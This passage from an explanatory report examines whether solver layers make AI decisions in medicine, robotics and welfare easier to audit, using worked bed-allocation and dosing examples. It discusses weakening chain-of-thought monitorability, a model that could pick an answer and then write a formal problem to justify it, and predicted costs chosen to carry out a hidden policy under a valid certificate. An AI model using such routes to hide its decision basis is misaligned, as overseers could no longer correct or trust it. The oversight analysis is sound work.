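# Auditable solver layers in neural systems and the oversight of high-stakes decisions

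## What a solver layer is and why it might help oversight

A solver layer is a module that produces an AI system's decision by solving a stated optimisation, planning or logic problem. It usually takes its inputs from a trained model, which converts material such as an X-ray, a dashcam image or a letter into the numbers, symbols or formulas that the problem needs. Inputs that the model produces are learned inputs.

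Solver layers interest people who oversee AI in medicine, credit, welfare and law, because a person can read a solver's rule, but nobody can yet read a large neural network in the same way. Oversight here means three jobs taken from *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body: auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. All three require finding what this report calls the decision basis, meaning the features of a case that determined the outcome, so that changing them would have changed it. A solver's rule may show the whole decision basis, or only the last step of a decision that the learned inputs had already settled.

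### Networks, optimisation problems and logic solvers

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Data enter as numbers and pass through successive layers, each of which multiplies them by weights, adds them up and applies a simple non-linear step. The last layer produces a prediction. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's predictions with known answers and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody chooses the weights one by one, and a single weight rarely has a meaning a person could put into words.

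An optimisation problem has an objective, the quantity to maximise or minimise, and constraints, the conditions a decision must meet. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers in Neural Architectures* (Katyal, 2024) gives the general form: minimise f₀(x; θ) subject to fᵢ(x; θ) ≤ 0 for every i, plus any equations that x must satisfy. Here x is the decision and θ is the parameters, the numbers that differ from case to case. The feasible set is the set of all decisions that satisfy the constraints. In a solver layer, a network supplies some or all of θ.

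Take an invented case. A hospital has two free beds and three patients who need one. A network has read their records and predicted how many years of life each would gain from a bed: 6 for patient A, 4 for B and 3 for C. The hospital's rule is to make the total gain as large as possible. Let x_A equal 1 if A gets a bed and 0 otherwise, and likewise for B and C. The solver then faces this problem:

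maximise 6x_A + 4x_B + 3x_C, subject to x_A + x_B + x_C ≤ 2.

There are eight ways to give or withhold the beds. Giving all three patients a bed breaks the constraint, so the feasible set contains the other seven. The solver picks A and B, who together gain 10 years. A and C would gain 9, B and C would gain 7, and every option that leaves a bed empty would gain 6 or less.

Anyone can check that answer by hand. Real problems can have too many options to list, but for many such problems a solver can return a certificate with its solution. The certificate is data that lets anyone check that the solution is correct without trusting the solver.

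A logic solver works on statements instead of quantities. Suppose it receives three statements: every patient on a ventilator gets a bed; C is on a ventilator; C does not get a bed. It reports that they cannot all be true. It can prove conclusions the same way. To prove from the first two statements that C must get a bed, it assumes that C does not get one and finds the contradiction. Some logic solvers also handle arithmetic, which matters for rules with income limits or age thresholds, and some can identify a minimal set of statements that cannot all be true. A planner, which is a related tool, takes a starting situation, a goal, and a list of actions with their conditions and effects, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal.

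### Three ways to combine them

The hospital example follows the oldest design, in which a network predicts numbers and an optimiser uses them. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial for operations researchers, describes this "predict-then-optimize" approach as long standard for decisions under uncertainty. Liu also points out that more accurate predictions do not, in general, produce better decisions. A more integrated design places the optimiser inside the network, so that training can send error signals back through the solution. OptNet was the first major attempt at this. Katyal explains that in such layers, the preceding part of the network can supply the constraints as well as the objective. The "two beds" in the hospital problem could then be a learned number too.

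In the second design, a network passes concepts to a rule base. A concept is a named, human-readable property, such as "pedestrian present". *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified driving task as an example. The input is a dashcam image, the concepts are green light, red light and pedestrian, and the rule is that the car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. For one image, the network might output a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. If the two are independent, the chance that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the rule yields "stop" with probability 0.92. In a hospital, a network could read charts and output concepts such as "needs a ventilator" or "stable on the ward", and written rules would then determine admission. Marconato and colleagues note that developers usually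 train such networks only on the final answers (stop or go), because labelling every concept in every image costs too much.

In the third design, a language model reads ordinary prose and writes the problem that a planner or logic solver then solves. This report calls that translation a formalisation, and calls it faithful if it preserves the meaning of the original text. *ABDA-NL* (2026) describes a tool for exploring arguments in which the language model turns an English request into a candidate formal statement, the user sees that exact statement, and a symbolic engine computes what follows. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2025) applies the design to food assistance in California. A language model encodes the eligibility rules, and a logic solver checks whether an agency's written explanation to an applicant is consistent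 with them. In the hospital, the model might read the admissions policy and write x_A + x_B + x_C ≤ 2. If the policy also reserved one bed for emergencies and the model missed that clause, the solver would correctly solve a problem that left out the reserved bed.

### The argument in four premises

The case for solver layers as an aid to oversight comes down to this:

1. A person can read the solver's rule and check its work.
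2. The decision follows from the rule and the inputs alone.
3. The inputs mean what their labels say.
4. A reviewer who has the rule and the inputs can therefore find and correct bad decisions.

In the hospital example, C's family might ask why B got the second bed. The reviewer opens the file, reads the rule, sees a 4 beside B and a 3 beside C, and confirms that no feasible choice has a higher total. Nothing else entered the calculation. If the family thinks the rule is wrong, for example because it ignores how long C has waited, they can object to it. If they think the 3 is wrong, they can ask for a doctor's opinion and for the solver to be run again. If a single network went straight from records to bed assignments, the family would have no explicit rule or score to challenge.

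### Where the appeal comes from

Much of this thinking goes back to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues against deploying an unreadable model and then building a second model to explain it. If the explanation matched the first model everywhere, it would be that model, and nobody would need the original. So any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, and one that agrees with the model 90% of the time misdescribes it in 10% of cases. Rudin defines an interpretable model as one whose form is constrained to be useful to people or to respect what they know of the domain. Such a model provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what the model computes.

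Rudin disputed the usual objection that readable models must be less accurate, calling it a myth at least for structured data with meaningful features. The main example was COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions and that draws on more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules using only age, sex and number of past offences had similar error rates. Using more factors also creates more chances for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-item forms will contain at least one mistake. Rudin suggested a mandate that would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where an equally good interpretable model exists.

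That argument applies only partly to solver layers. A clerk can look up someone's age and prior offences, but the 6, 4 and 3 in the hospital example are a network's estimates. Rudin's guarantee of a faithful explanation covers how the solver allocates beds from those numbers, but not how the network derives the numbers from the records. In one of Rudin's own examples, a medical network had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which identifies the type of machine, not the patient's anatomy. If a network like that supplied the life-year estimates, the type of machine could be part of the decision basis even though every line of the solver's problem looked in order. Still, a short list of rules over raw pixels or words is hardly an option, so for images and free text a readable last step may be the closest available thing to what Rudin wanted.

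Researchers in neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to symbolic reasoning, make broader claims. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, present the combination as crucial to reliable and trustworthy systems and as suited to high-stakes domains. They also grade systems by the assurances they offer, from networks that need outside validation to ones that satisfy their requirements by design, so a reviewer can infer little from the word "neurosymbolic" alone about how much someone has verified. Marconato and colleagues list four benefits of pairing a concept network with rules: performance on complex inputs, outputs that comply with the rules, concepts that other systems can reuse, and decisions that users can trace back to concepts. They say the last two depend on the network attaching the right meanings to its concepts. Emile van Krieken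 and Antonio Vergari co-authored both papers, so researchers within the field share this concern.

The most recent reason for interest in solver layers is that the main alternative, monitoring a model's written reasoning, is becoming less useful. Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that overseers could read this text for signs of intended misbehaviour, though the method is imperfect and may be fragile. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026), published by the UK institute on 2 December 2026, reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than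 they had anticipated.

One of the institute's tests measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any steps down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems that would take about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models reason more capably without visible steps, and that some kinds of later training increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. OpenAI's researchers describe both measures as imperfect proxies, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models scale.

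If written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model is doing, a formal record looks more useful by comparison. *SCOPE* (2026), which describes a theorem-proving system, contrasts prose explanations, which can differ from a model's real reasons, with symbolic steps, which a third party can inspect and re-verify. But the record shows only which step the model chose, not why. In the design where a language model writes the solver's problem, a model that can silently do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics could also settle on an answer first and then write a problem that yields it. The institute's findings are not about solver layers, and they support using them mainly by weakening the case for relying on written reasoning.

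### Which premises are in dispute

Few people dispute that a person can read a solver's rule and check its work when the problem is small and people wrote the rule. This is less certain when the problem has thousands of constraints, or when training sets the constraints, as it can in OptNet-style layers.

Whether a decision follows from the rule and the inputs alone depends on how engineers built the system. The Semantic Loss, one of four neurosymbolic architectures that Marconato and colleagues compare, uses the rules only as a penalty during training. At decision time, an ordinary network produces the answer without the rules, so the system has no solver layer in the sense used here. A system can also include a real solver but use it for almost none of the reasoning. In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) trained a small language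 model to solve school mathematics problems with Prolog, a logic programming language. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model learned to reason in ordinary language and call Prolog just for the final computation. Rewarding symbolic structure produced programs that a reviewer could fully audit, but the model was less accurate.

The premise that inputs match their labels draws the most criticism, and it can fail in a different way in each design. A predicted number may reflect something other than the quantity named in its label. A concept network may learn a reasoning shortcut, a wrong assignment of meanings that still gives the right final answers in training. A formalisation may be unfaithful, in which case the solver can make an answer "look more rigorous without making it more correct" (*Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models*, 2026).

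The last premise is partly about people. A reviewer who sees a 4 beside B and a 3 beside C still needs an independent way to check whether the 3 is right, and the time and inclination to do so. Even a clear warning from a solver may not settle whether the decision was correct. When Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla's system finds a contradiction, it shows that the agency's explanation doesn't justify the decision under the law, but the applicant may still have been ineligible.

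## How an optimisation layer decides, learns and can be checked

The argument for solver layers starts with the claims that a person can read the solver's rule and check its work, and that the decision follows from the rule and the inputs alone. Optimisation layers are good for testing both claims because a person can work through a small one by hand.

The best-known design comes from Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*. Their layer outputs the solution z of this problem:

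minimise ½zᵀQz + qᵀz, subject to Az = b and Gz ≤ h.

Here z is the list of numbers that make up the decision, and Q and q define the objective. Each row of A, paired with an entry of b, is an equation that z must satisfy. Each row of G, paired with an entry of h, is a limit on z. This is a quadratic program. Amos and Kolter require the objective to be convex (bowl-shaped or flat), so the solver can't get stuck at a point that is only locally best. The previous layer of the network can set any of the six parameters, and training can adjust them like ordinary weights.

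### One decision worked by hand

Suppose a network reads a patient's record and outputs a drug dose a, and the hospital allows a dose of at most b. The layer picks the permitted dose z that is nearest to the network's number:

minimise ½(z − a)², subject to z ≤ b.

This is an OptNet problem with Q = 1, q = −a, G = 1 and h = b. (Expanding the square also gives a term ½a², which doesn't affect the answer because it doesn't contain z.) If b is 3, the answer is 3 when a is 5 and 2 when a is 2.

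With hundreds of variables, nobody can see the answer at a glance. OptNet's solver starts from a rough guess and improves it step by step until it meets the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. These use one extra number per constraint, called a multiplier and written λ here. Katyal gives the standard theorem: in a convex problem, a decision is optimal if and only if it and its multipliers together satisfy four conditions. For the dose problem they are:

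1. The dose respects the limit: z ≤ b.
2. The multiplier is not negative: λ ≥ 0.
3. Either the dose is at the limit or the multiplier is zero: λ(z − b) = 0.
4. The pull towards the network's number and the push from the limit cancel out: z − a + λ = 0.

The fourth condition gives λ = 2 when a = 5 and z = 3, and λ = 0 when a = 2 and z = 2. The table also lists how much the dose changes when a or b changes slightly.

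| Network's dose a | Limit b | Decision z | Multiplier λ | dz/da | dz/db |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An auditor can use the multiplier to see which part of the problem determined the dose. A multiplier of 2 means that the limit reduced the dose, while a multiplier of 0 means that the limit had no effect and the layer returned the network's number unchanged. The size of the multiplier is the rate at which the objective would improve if someone relaxed the limit. For example, raising b from 3 to 3.1 lowers the objective from ½(3 − 5)² = 2 to ½(3.1 − 5)² = 1.805, a fall of 0.195, which is close to 2 × 0.1.

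This helps to find the decision basis, but only for small changes. When a = 5, dz/da is zero, yet the patient's record still mattered, because an output of 2 would have lowered the dose, although 4.9 or 50 would have left it at 3. Finding a larger change that would have altered the decision requires a search, as in the explanation method CF-OPT. When the multiplier is zero, the reason for the dose lies entirely inside the network.

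### How training passes through the solver

Training works backwards from an error, so it needs to know how much a small change in each of the layer's inputs would change the solution. One approach is to record every step that the solver takes and differentiate them all, but that makes the network much larger and slower. Amos and Kolter use implicit differentiation instead. The KKT conditions hold at the solution both before and after a small change in the inputs, so the changes themselves must satisfy equations. For the dose problem, the fourth and third conditions give

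dz − da + dλ = 0

λ(dz − db) + (z − b)dλ = 0.

When a = 5, the dose is at the limit and λ = 2, so the second equation reduces to 2(dz − db) = 0. The dose therefore changes one for one with the limit, and small changes in a don't affect it. When a = 2, we have λ = 0 and z − b = −1, so the second equation gives dλ = 0 and the first reduces to dz = da.

A full OptNet layer does the same thing with matrices. Its solver has already factorised almost the same matrix to find the solution, so computing the gradients takes very little extra computation. Amos and Kolter also prove that if Q is positive definite (the bowl is curved in every direction) and no equation in Az = b follows from the others, the solution has an ordinary derivative at almost every setting of the parameters. In the dose problem the exception is a = b, where the derivative is 1 on one side and 0 on the other.

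When the limit binds, the zero gradient prevents training from correcting the network's dose. Suppose the right dose for the patient was 2, but the network's output was 5 and the layer returned 3. With a training error of ½(z − 2)², where z is the layer's output, the error signal at that output is 3 − 2 = 1. The signal that reaches the network's dose is 1 × 0 = 0, so training would not correct the 5, or even a 50. The uncorrected number still appears in the file under the label "dose". This matters whenever developers train a predictor on the quality of the resulting decisions.

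If the limit is also learned, it receives an error signal of 1 × 1 = 1, and training lowers it from 3 towards 2. Training therefore compensates for a mistake in the dose estimate by changing the limit. A reviewer who later took the learned limit to be the hospital's safety policy would be wrong.

### Later layers and discrete choices

OptNet handles only quadratic programs. Katyal describes how researchers extended the idea in 2019 to a large class of convex problems by converting them into a common form, called a cone program, and differentiating that. *Differentiation Through Black-Box Quadratic Programming Solvers* (2024) proves that computing the gradients of a quadratic program requires only its solution and a list of the constraints that hold with equality there. Developers can therefore keep a well-tested solver instead of one built specially for training, which should make an auditor's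 job a little easier. *A Fully First-Order Layer for Differentiable Optimization* (Zhao, Mo and colleagues, 2025) avoids the computationally demanding second derivatives that earlier methods needed.

Yes-or-no decisions need different treatment. In the earlier hospital example, two beds are free and patients A, B and C have predicted gains of 6, 4 and 3 years. Raising C's predicted gain from 3 to 3.5 doesn't change who gets a bed, but raising it past 4 moves the second bed from B to C all at once. The decision's gradient is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jump, so it provides no usable signal for training.

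Developers get around this by smoothing the problem. During training, they can let the solver assign fractions of a bed and add a small curved term to the objective so that the fractions change gradually. They can also add random noise to the predictions, solve the problem many times and average the results. The share of runs in which C gets the bed then rises smoothly as C's number rises. A third method is to solve the problem once more with shifted inputs and treat the difference between the two solutions as a gradient. The deployed system can still run the exact solver on the original problem. SATNet, a layer that learns logical rules, also uses a smoothed version of a logic problem.

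### When training writes the rule

In their main demonstration, Amos and Kolter trained a layer to solve 4 × 4 Sudoku, which uses the numbers 1 to 4, without giving it the rules. They represented each cell by four numbers, so z had 64 entries, and fed the given cells in through q. The only constraints they wrote by hand kept the entries of z from going negative. They left the matrix A, which had to encode the rules, to be learned in training.

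The OptNet layer was trained on 9,000 solved puzzles and tested on 1,000 others. A conventional network of ten convolutional layers with 512 filters each, trained for comparison, fitted its training puzzles but did much worse on new ones. The OptNet layer learned most of the constraints within three passes through the data and generalised far better. A program that has the rules solves such puzzles trivially, so the achievement was to learn hard constraints from examples.

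The trained layer is harder for an auditor to read, because it contains a matrix of numbers and no line that says "each row contains each number once". Many different matrices can also express the same rule. Amos and Kolter note that multiplying a constraint and its limit by the same factor changes nothing, so z ≤ 3 and 2z ≤ 6 are the same condition. Equations can also be combined. The pair x + y = 4 and x − y = 2 is equivalent to x = 3 and y = 1, but a reader has to do some algebra to see it. In a matrix with dozens of rows, a reviewer could fail to recognise a correct rule.

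Another of their experiments gives some idea of how readable a learned rule can be. The task was to recover a clean signal from a noisy one. A standard method, which penalises differences between neighbouring points, had a test error of 16.5. Starting from random numbers, the OptNet layer learned a matrix that Amos and Kolter could interpret. It was mostly zeros, with a few adjacent entries of opposite sign, much like the matrix in the standard method. But its test error was 53.3, worse than an ordinary network's 29.8. When they started from the standard matrix and let training adjust it, the error fell to 14.4. This is one small experiment, but it favours starting from a rule that people wrote. Amos and Kolter also had the advantage of already knowing what a sensible matrix looked like, which many auditors would not.

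Writing a layer as an optimisation problem does not guarantee that it is readable, either. If we turn the dose problem around so that the constraint is z ≥ 0, the solution is a when a is positive and 0 otherwise. This is the simple non-linear step that most neural networks apply between their layers. Amos and Kolter prove that an OptNet layer can reproduce an ordinary network layer of this type, so someone could rebuild an unreadable network entirely out of solver layers.

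### What a certificate proves

In a convex problem, the multipliers serve as the certificate that a solution is optimal, so nobody has to trust the solver. To check the dose of 3, an auditor substitutes z = 3 and λ = 2 into the four conditions: 3 ≤ 3, 2 ≥ 0, 2 × (3 − 3) = 0, and 3 − 5 + 2 = 0. If a faulty solver returned 2.5, no multiplier would satisfy all four conditions. The dose would be below the limit, so the third condition would force λ to be 0, and the fourth would then give 2.5 − 5 + 0 = −2.5 instead of zero.

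Checking a solution also takes less computation than finding one. The computation needed to solve a quadratic program exactly grows with the cube of the number of variables or constraints, while the computation needed to check the optimality conditions grows roughly with the square and involves only multiplication and addition. A regulator could run an independent checking program without access to the vendor's solver.

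The bed problem also has a certificate. Each patient's gain from a bed can be written as 4 years plus a difference, which is 2 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. An allocation's total gain is then 4 years for each bed used, plus the differences for the patients who get the beds. With two beds, the first part is at most 8 years and the differences add at most 2, so no allocation can gain more than 10. Giving the beds to A and B gains exactly 10, which proves that this allocation is optimal without listing the other options.

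The certificate proves that, given the inputs, the decision is feasible and no feasible decision scores better. It does not prove that the inputs are true or that the objective is fair. Suppose the network had overestimated C's gain as 5. The solver would then choose A and C, with a total of 11. The same charge of 4 would give surpluses of 2, 0 and 1, so no allocation could beat 8 + 3 = 11. The certificate would still be valid, but B would have lost a bed because of a prediction error.

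Certificates also show that the rule and the inputs do not always determine the decision. If B and C both had a predicted gain of 4, then A with B and A with C would both total 10, and both would pass the check. Whether B or C gets the bed might then depend on the order of the records in the file. A quadratic program with a positive definite Q avoids this problem because it has only one solution. In other cases, the designers need to write a tie-break into the rule so that the decision does not depend on incidental details of the software.

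Many discrete problems have no certificate as short as the one for the beds. The solver may have to log every branch of the search it ruled out, and the log can be far too long for a person to read, though a program can still check it line by line.

### Large problems

A critic could object that this replaces one unreadable object with another. A quadratic program with 1,000 variables and 1,000 limits has a million entries in G alone. Amos and Kolter thought their layer was practical up to about that size, a little under 1,000 variables. Butler and Kwon (2021), in *Efficient differentiable quadratic programming layers*, found it hard to use above about 100 variables and built an alternative that was roughly ten times faster on medium-sized problems. Katyal describes methods for cone programs that scale to millions of variables, and nobody is going to read a problem of that size number by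 number.

A short rule can generate a large problem. "No ward may take more patients than it has beds" is one sentence, however many wards it covers. A reviewer can read the rule, and a program can confirm that it produced the rows in the matrix. These checks aren't possible for a matrix learned in training, because no written rule produced it.

The objection is stronger when somebody asks why a particular person lost out. In the two-bed case, the multiplier gives a decent answer. A bed was worth 4 years that day, and C's predicted gain was 3. In a regional system where beds, nurses and ambulances all constrain one another, the answer might be a list of 300 tight constraints with a multiplier for each. The list would be correct but wouldn't explain much to the family. So a person with the right software can check the work of a very large solver, but can read its rule only if people wrote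 that rule compactly.

### Fixed and learned constraints

The guarantee people most want from a solver layer is that it will never break a rule. If the hospital fixes the maximum dose at 3, the layer never returns more than 3, whatever the network outputs. An auditor can rely on this limit without understanding the network.

Suppose the network also sets the limit, and for one patient it outputs a dose of 5 and a limit of 7. The layer returns 5 with a multiplier of 0, and the certificate is valid. The decision respects the limit, but the guarantee is now meaningless because the limit is itself a network output. OptNet permits this by design. Butler and Kwon assume that all the parameters of their problem are trainable "rather than simply being supplied by the user". That is sensible if the aim is to discover hidden structure, as in Sudoku, but it is a poor way to enforce a dosing policy.

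A learned constraint is easier to review if it stays the same across cases. The Sudoku matrix stayed the same for every puzzle after training, so a reviewer could study and test it before deployment. When a network calculates a new limit for each patient, the reviewer has to repeat that work each time.

A designer can also let training adjust how a system behaves near a limit without letting it move the limit. Miao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Opt-ODENet* for a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. They fixed the minimum safe distance and used training to set one number, which controlled how quickly the vehicle could approach that distance. The learned value was 13.38, which an engineer can inspect and test.

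Miao and colleagues also compared ways of training the controller. Without the solver layer, it got closest to the target, with a mean error of 0.16, but collided. Adding the layer only after training prevented the collision but raised the error to 0.71. Training with the layer in place and using the learned setting also prevented the collision, with an error of 0.20. Training through the solver therefore kept most of the performance while enforcing a human-written limit. The test had one obstacle, and they assumed that the vehicle's dynamics and the safe region were known.

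### Solvers as safety filters

Miao and colleagues' layer is a safety filter, which is probably the strongest case for putting a solver after a network. The network outputs an action, and the solver changes it only as much as the constraints require. The dose problem is a one-dimensional version of this.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built a filter called AEGIS for robot arms that run on vision-language-action models. These are networks that turn camera images and a spoken-style instruction, such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", directly into movements. AEGIS solves

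minimise ‖u − u_net‖², subject to ḣ(x) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here u_net is the network's movement command, u is the command that the robot carries out, and x describes the positions and shapes of the gripper and the obstacle. The function h is a control barrier function. It is positive while the two are apart and falls to zero when they touch, and ḣ is its rate of change. Hu and colleagues set α(h) to 10h. If h is roughly the gap, the gripper may approach the obstacle at up to 50 centimetres per second when they are 5 centimetres apart, at up to 10 when they are 1 centimetre apart, and not at all when they touch. A gripper that starts clear of the obstacle and stays within these limits at every instant never hits it.

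Hu and colleagues tested the filter on SafeLIBERO, a set of 32 simulated tabletop scenes with obstacles near the target or in the arm's path. Over 1,600 episodes, the filter raised the share without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task completion also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the robot no longer knocked things over and blocked its own way. The solver took about a third of a millisecond per step. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) reports 82.81% collision avoidance on the same benchmark with the constraint built into the process that generates the movement. That score is higher, but an auditor can't compare the network's finished command with a corrected one, as the separate filter allows.

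These are large gains, and the network needed no retraining, but the filter accounts for only some of the robot's behaviour. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extended AEGIS to protect the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper, and found that the filter corrected about a quarter of the control steps. The other three quarters match the dose problem with a multiplier of 0, because the robot does what the network commanded and the solver's record contains no reason for it. A safety filter can therefore show why the arm swerved, but not why it was reaching for that object.

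Agarwal's filter also leaves a gap for auditors when no movement satisfies all the constraints. The system logs the problem and carries out the network's original command. Those steps cannot have a certificate of optimality, because no feasible decision existed. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an emergency stop in the same situation. Whether the decision follows from the rule can therefore depend on a fallback that is not part of the optimisation problem.

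### The filter sees only an estimate

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper in their system will not hit the obstacle, assuming the system has identified the obstacle correctly and its model of the obstacle encloses the whole object. Yet 31.1% of episodes included a collision. They attribute the collisions mainly to the perception stage, where a vision-language model names the obstacle, a detector finds it in the image, and depth data give its shape. Some collisions also involved parts of the arm that the filter did not cover. The solver worked correctly on the numbers it received. If the gap was really 2 centimetres and the estimate was 5, the solver would have allowed 50 centimetres per second where 20 was the safe maximum, and the log would show that the constraint was satisfied.

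Park and colleagues' experiments isolate this dependence. One of their comparison filters received the obstacle's true position at the start of each episode and never updated it. In one set of tasks with a stationary obstacle close to the target, it cut the collision rate from 95.0% to 9.0%. When the obstacle moved during the episode, the rate was 90.5% with the filter and 90.0% without it. The rule was the same and the solver still solved its problem correctly, but the obstacle's position was out of date. The filter made similarly little difference in two of the other three sets of tasks with moving obstacles.

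Park and colleagues' own filter updates the positions at every step, and it reduced the 90.5% to 30.5%. It has to infer which object the robot is trying to pick up, since the gripper must be free to touch that one. It infers this from a small part of the network's internal activity and treats everything else as an obstacle. If no object stands out clearly, it defaults to the cautious option and treats them all as obstacles. The network's internal state therefore determines which constraints the solver gets, so even a hand-written rule such as "avoid every obstacle" depends on a learned classification of which objects are obstacles.

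Agarwal's tests measured how much imperfect estimates weaken the filter's protection. Across six kinds of hazard motion, the filter reduced the collision rate from 65.62% to 27.27%. Any disturbance of the hazard of more than a millimetre counted as a collision. The rates below are for the condition where the hazard moved furthest.

| Information available to the filter | Collision rate |
|---|---|
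| No filter | 45.99% |
| Position estimated once, at the start | 30.29% |
| Position tracked by camera | 22.44% |
| Exact shape and motion, from the simulator | 18.43% |

Better information accounts for much of the improvement, though the estimated-once version also used a different text prompt to find the object. Even with exact information, the collision rate was 18.43%. Agarwal notes that the real system, unlike the theory, applies commands in discrete steps, approximates how the arm's links move, and does not model the hazard's velocity. Agarwal therefore treats the drop in collisions as an experimental result and does not claim a guarantee for moving hazards.

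In 6 of 624 episodes in the same tests, the system gave the hazard a plausible but wrong name, and the filter then guarded a different object. The overall collision rate was the same as when the filter received the correct name, so an investigator would not have found the error from the summary statistics, or from the solver's record, where those six episodes would look like any others.

Even with better rules, a system still has to perceive the scene. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes trained safety filters and compares versions that receive exact obstacle positions with versions that work from images and language. Both kinds reduced collisions, but on two of the tasks collision rates stayed high for the versions that had to interpret images.

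Engineers can design a filter to allow for uncertainty about the current state. The barrier guarantee applies to the true state of the world, which sensors rarely measure exactly. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) therefore requires each action to be safe in every state consistent with the sensor readings. For a gap estimated at 5 centimetres, give or take 3, the robot would have to move as if the gap were 2.

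*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) applies this idea to neural networks that estimate the state. While the system runs, a verification tool calculates the range of estimates the network could have produced if an attacker had altered its input by up to a set amount. The filter then looks for an action that is safe across the whole range. In a simulation of a vehicle that located itself by its distance from four landmarks, a standard filter let some runs leave the safe area when the readings were under attack, while the new filter kept every run inside. In a taxiing test, the new filter kept an aircraft on the runway despite altered camera images that drove an unprotected aircraft off it.

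This improves on a filter that treats the estimate as the truth, and it gives an auditor something specific to examine. The proof holds only if the attack stays within the assumed strength and the network's ordinary error stays within a bound that engineers measure after training. The computation needed to prepare the filter also grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the state, and the runway problem had only three.

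## Predicted costs that settle the outcome before the solver runs

The third premise of the argument is that the solver's inputs accurately represent the quantities they are labeled as. A robot's safety filter can violate this premise by accident, when a distance estimated from camera images is wrong. Predicted numbers in an objective are harder to oversee, because they can determine the entire decision before the solver runs, and some training methods do not reward a network for keeping them accurate.

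In the hospital example, patients A, B and C had predicted gains of 6, 4 and 3 years. If the prediction for C were 5 instead, the second bed would go to C rather than B, and the certificate would still be valid. The solver can't check whether the 5 is a good forecast, a bad one, or a number somebody picked to get C a bed.

### Any feasible decision has costs that justify it

Researchers call the numbers that multiply the decisions in a linear objective "costs", even when the solver maximises the total. In a problem with only yes-or-no choices, the right costs can make any feasible decision the solver's only possible answer.

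Let x be the feasible decision that someone wants, with xᵢ = 1 for each yes and xᵢ = 0 for each no. Set each cost to cᵢ = 2xᵢ − 1, which gives 1 for every yes and −1 for every no. Compare x with any other feasible decision y. Choices on which they agree add the same amount to both totals. Where x has a 1 and y has a 0, x scores 1 and y scores 0, and where x has a 0 and y has a 1, x scores 0 and y scores −1. The total for x is therefore higher by exactly 1 for each choice on which they differ. Since they differ on at least one choice, x has the highest total, whatever the constraints are.

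Costs of −1, 1 and 1 would send the beds to B and C, because those two total 2 and no other allocation totals more than 1. A reviewer might notice the negative gain, but adding 4 to each number gives 3, 5 and 5, which look like ordinary forecasts and produce the same allocation.

The same method can carry out a whole policy. Suppose a network had learned to favour patients with private insurance. It could identify the two patients this policy favours and output 5 for each of them and 3 for the third, and the solver would then carry out the policy in every case. The file would list years of life and the certificate would be valid, but the decision would be based on insurance status. The solver would only guarantee that no more than two patients got a bed.

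The proof assumes that the network can output any numbers, and restricting those numbers limits which outcomes it can produce. If every gain has to be positive, for example, no prediction can make the solver leave a bed empty. The proof also shows only that such costs exist, and whether training produces them is an empirical question.

Inverse optimisation starts from a decision and finds the objectives that would make it the best one. Analysts use it to infer what people value from the choices they make. Usually more than one set of objectives fits. Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026), in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*, call the set of all costs that make a solution optimal its optimality cone. In the bed problem, A and C win whenever both their gains are positive and larger than B's. The costs (6, 4, 5), (600, 4, 5) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.2) all lie in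 that cone, so an analyst can't tell from the decision alone which of them produced it.

To choose among the candidate costs, an analyst must add an assumption, such as preferring those closest to an earlier estimate. If the earlier estimate was (6, 4, 3), the closest costs that favour A and C are just past (6, 3.5, 3.5). Someone who wanted C to get the bed could use the same calculation to find the least conspicuous numbers. Changing two forecasts by just over half a year each would be enough, and few reviewers could show that either number was wrong.

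### Two ways to train the predictor

One measure of a predict-then-optimise system, such as the hospital's, is regret, the amount by which its decision falls short of the best decision given the true values. If the true gains were 6, 4 and 3 years, predicting 5 for C would produce a total gain of 9 years instead of 10, a regret of 1 year.

For a linear problem in which the solver minimises a total cost, Liu writes the regret for one case as

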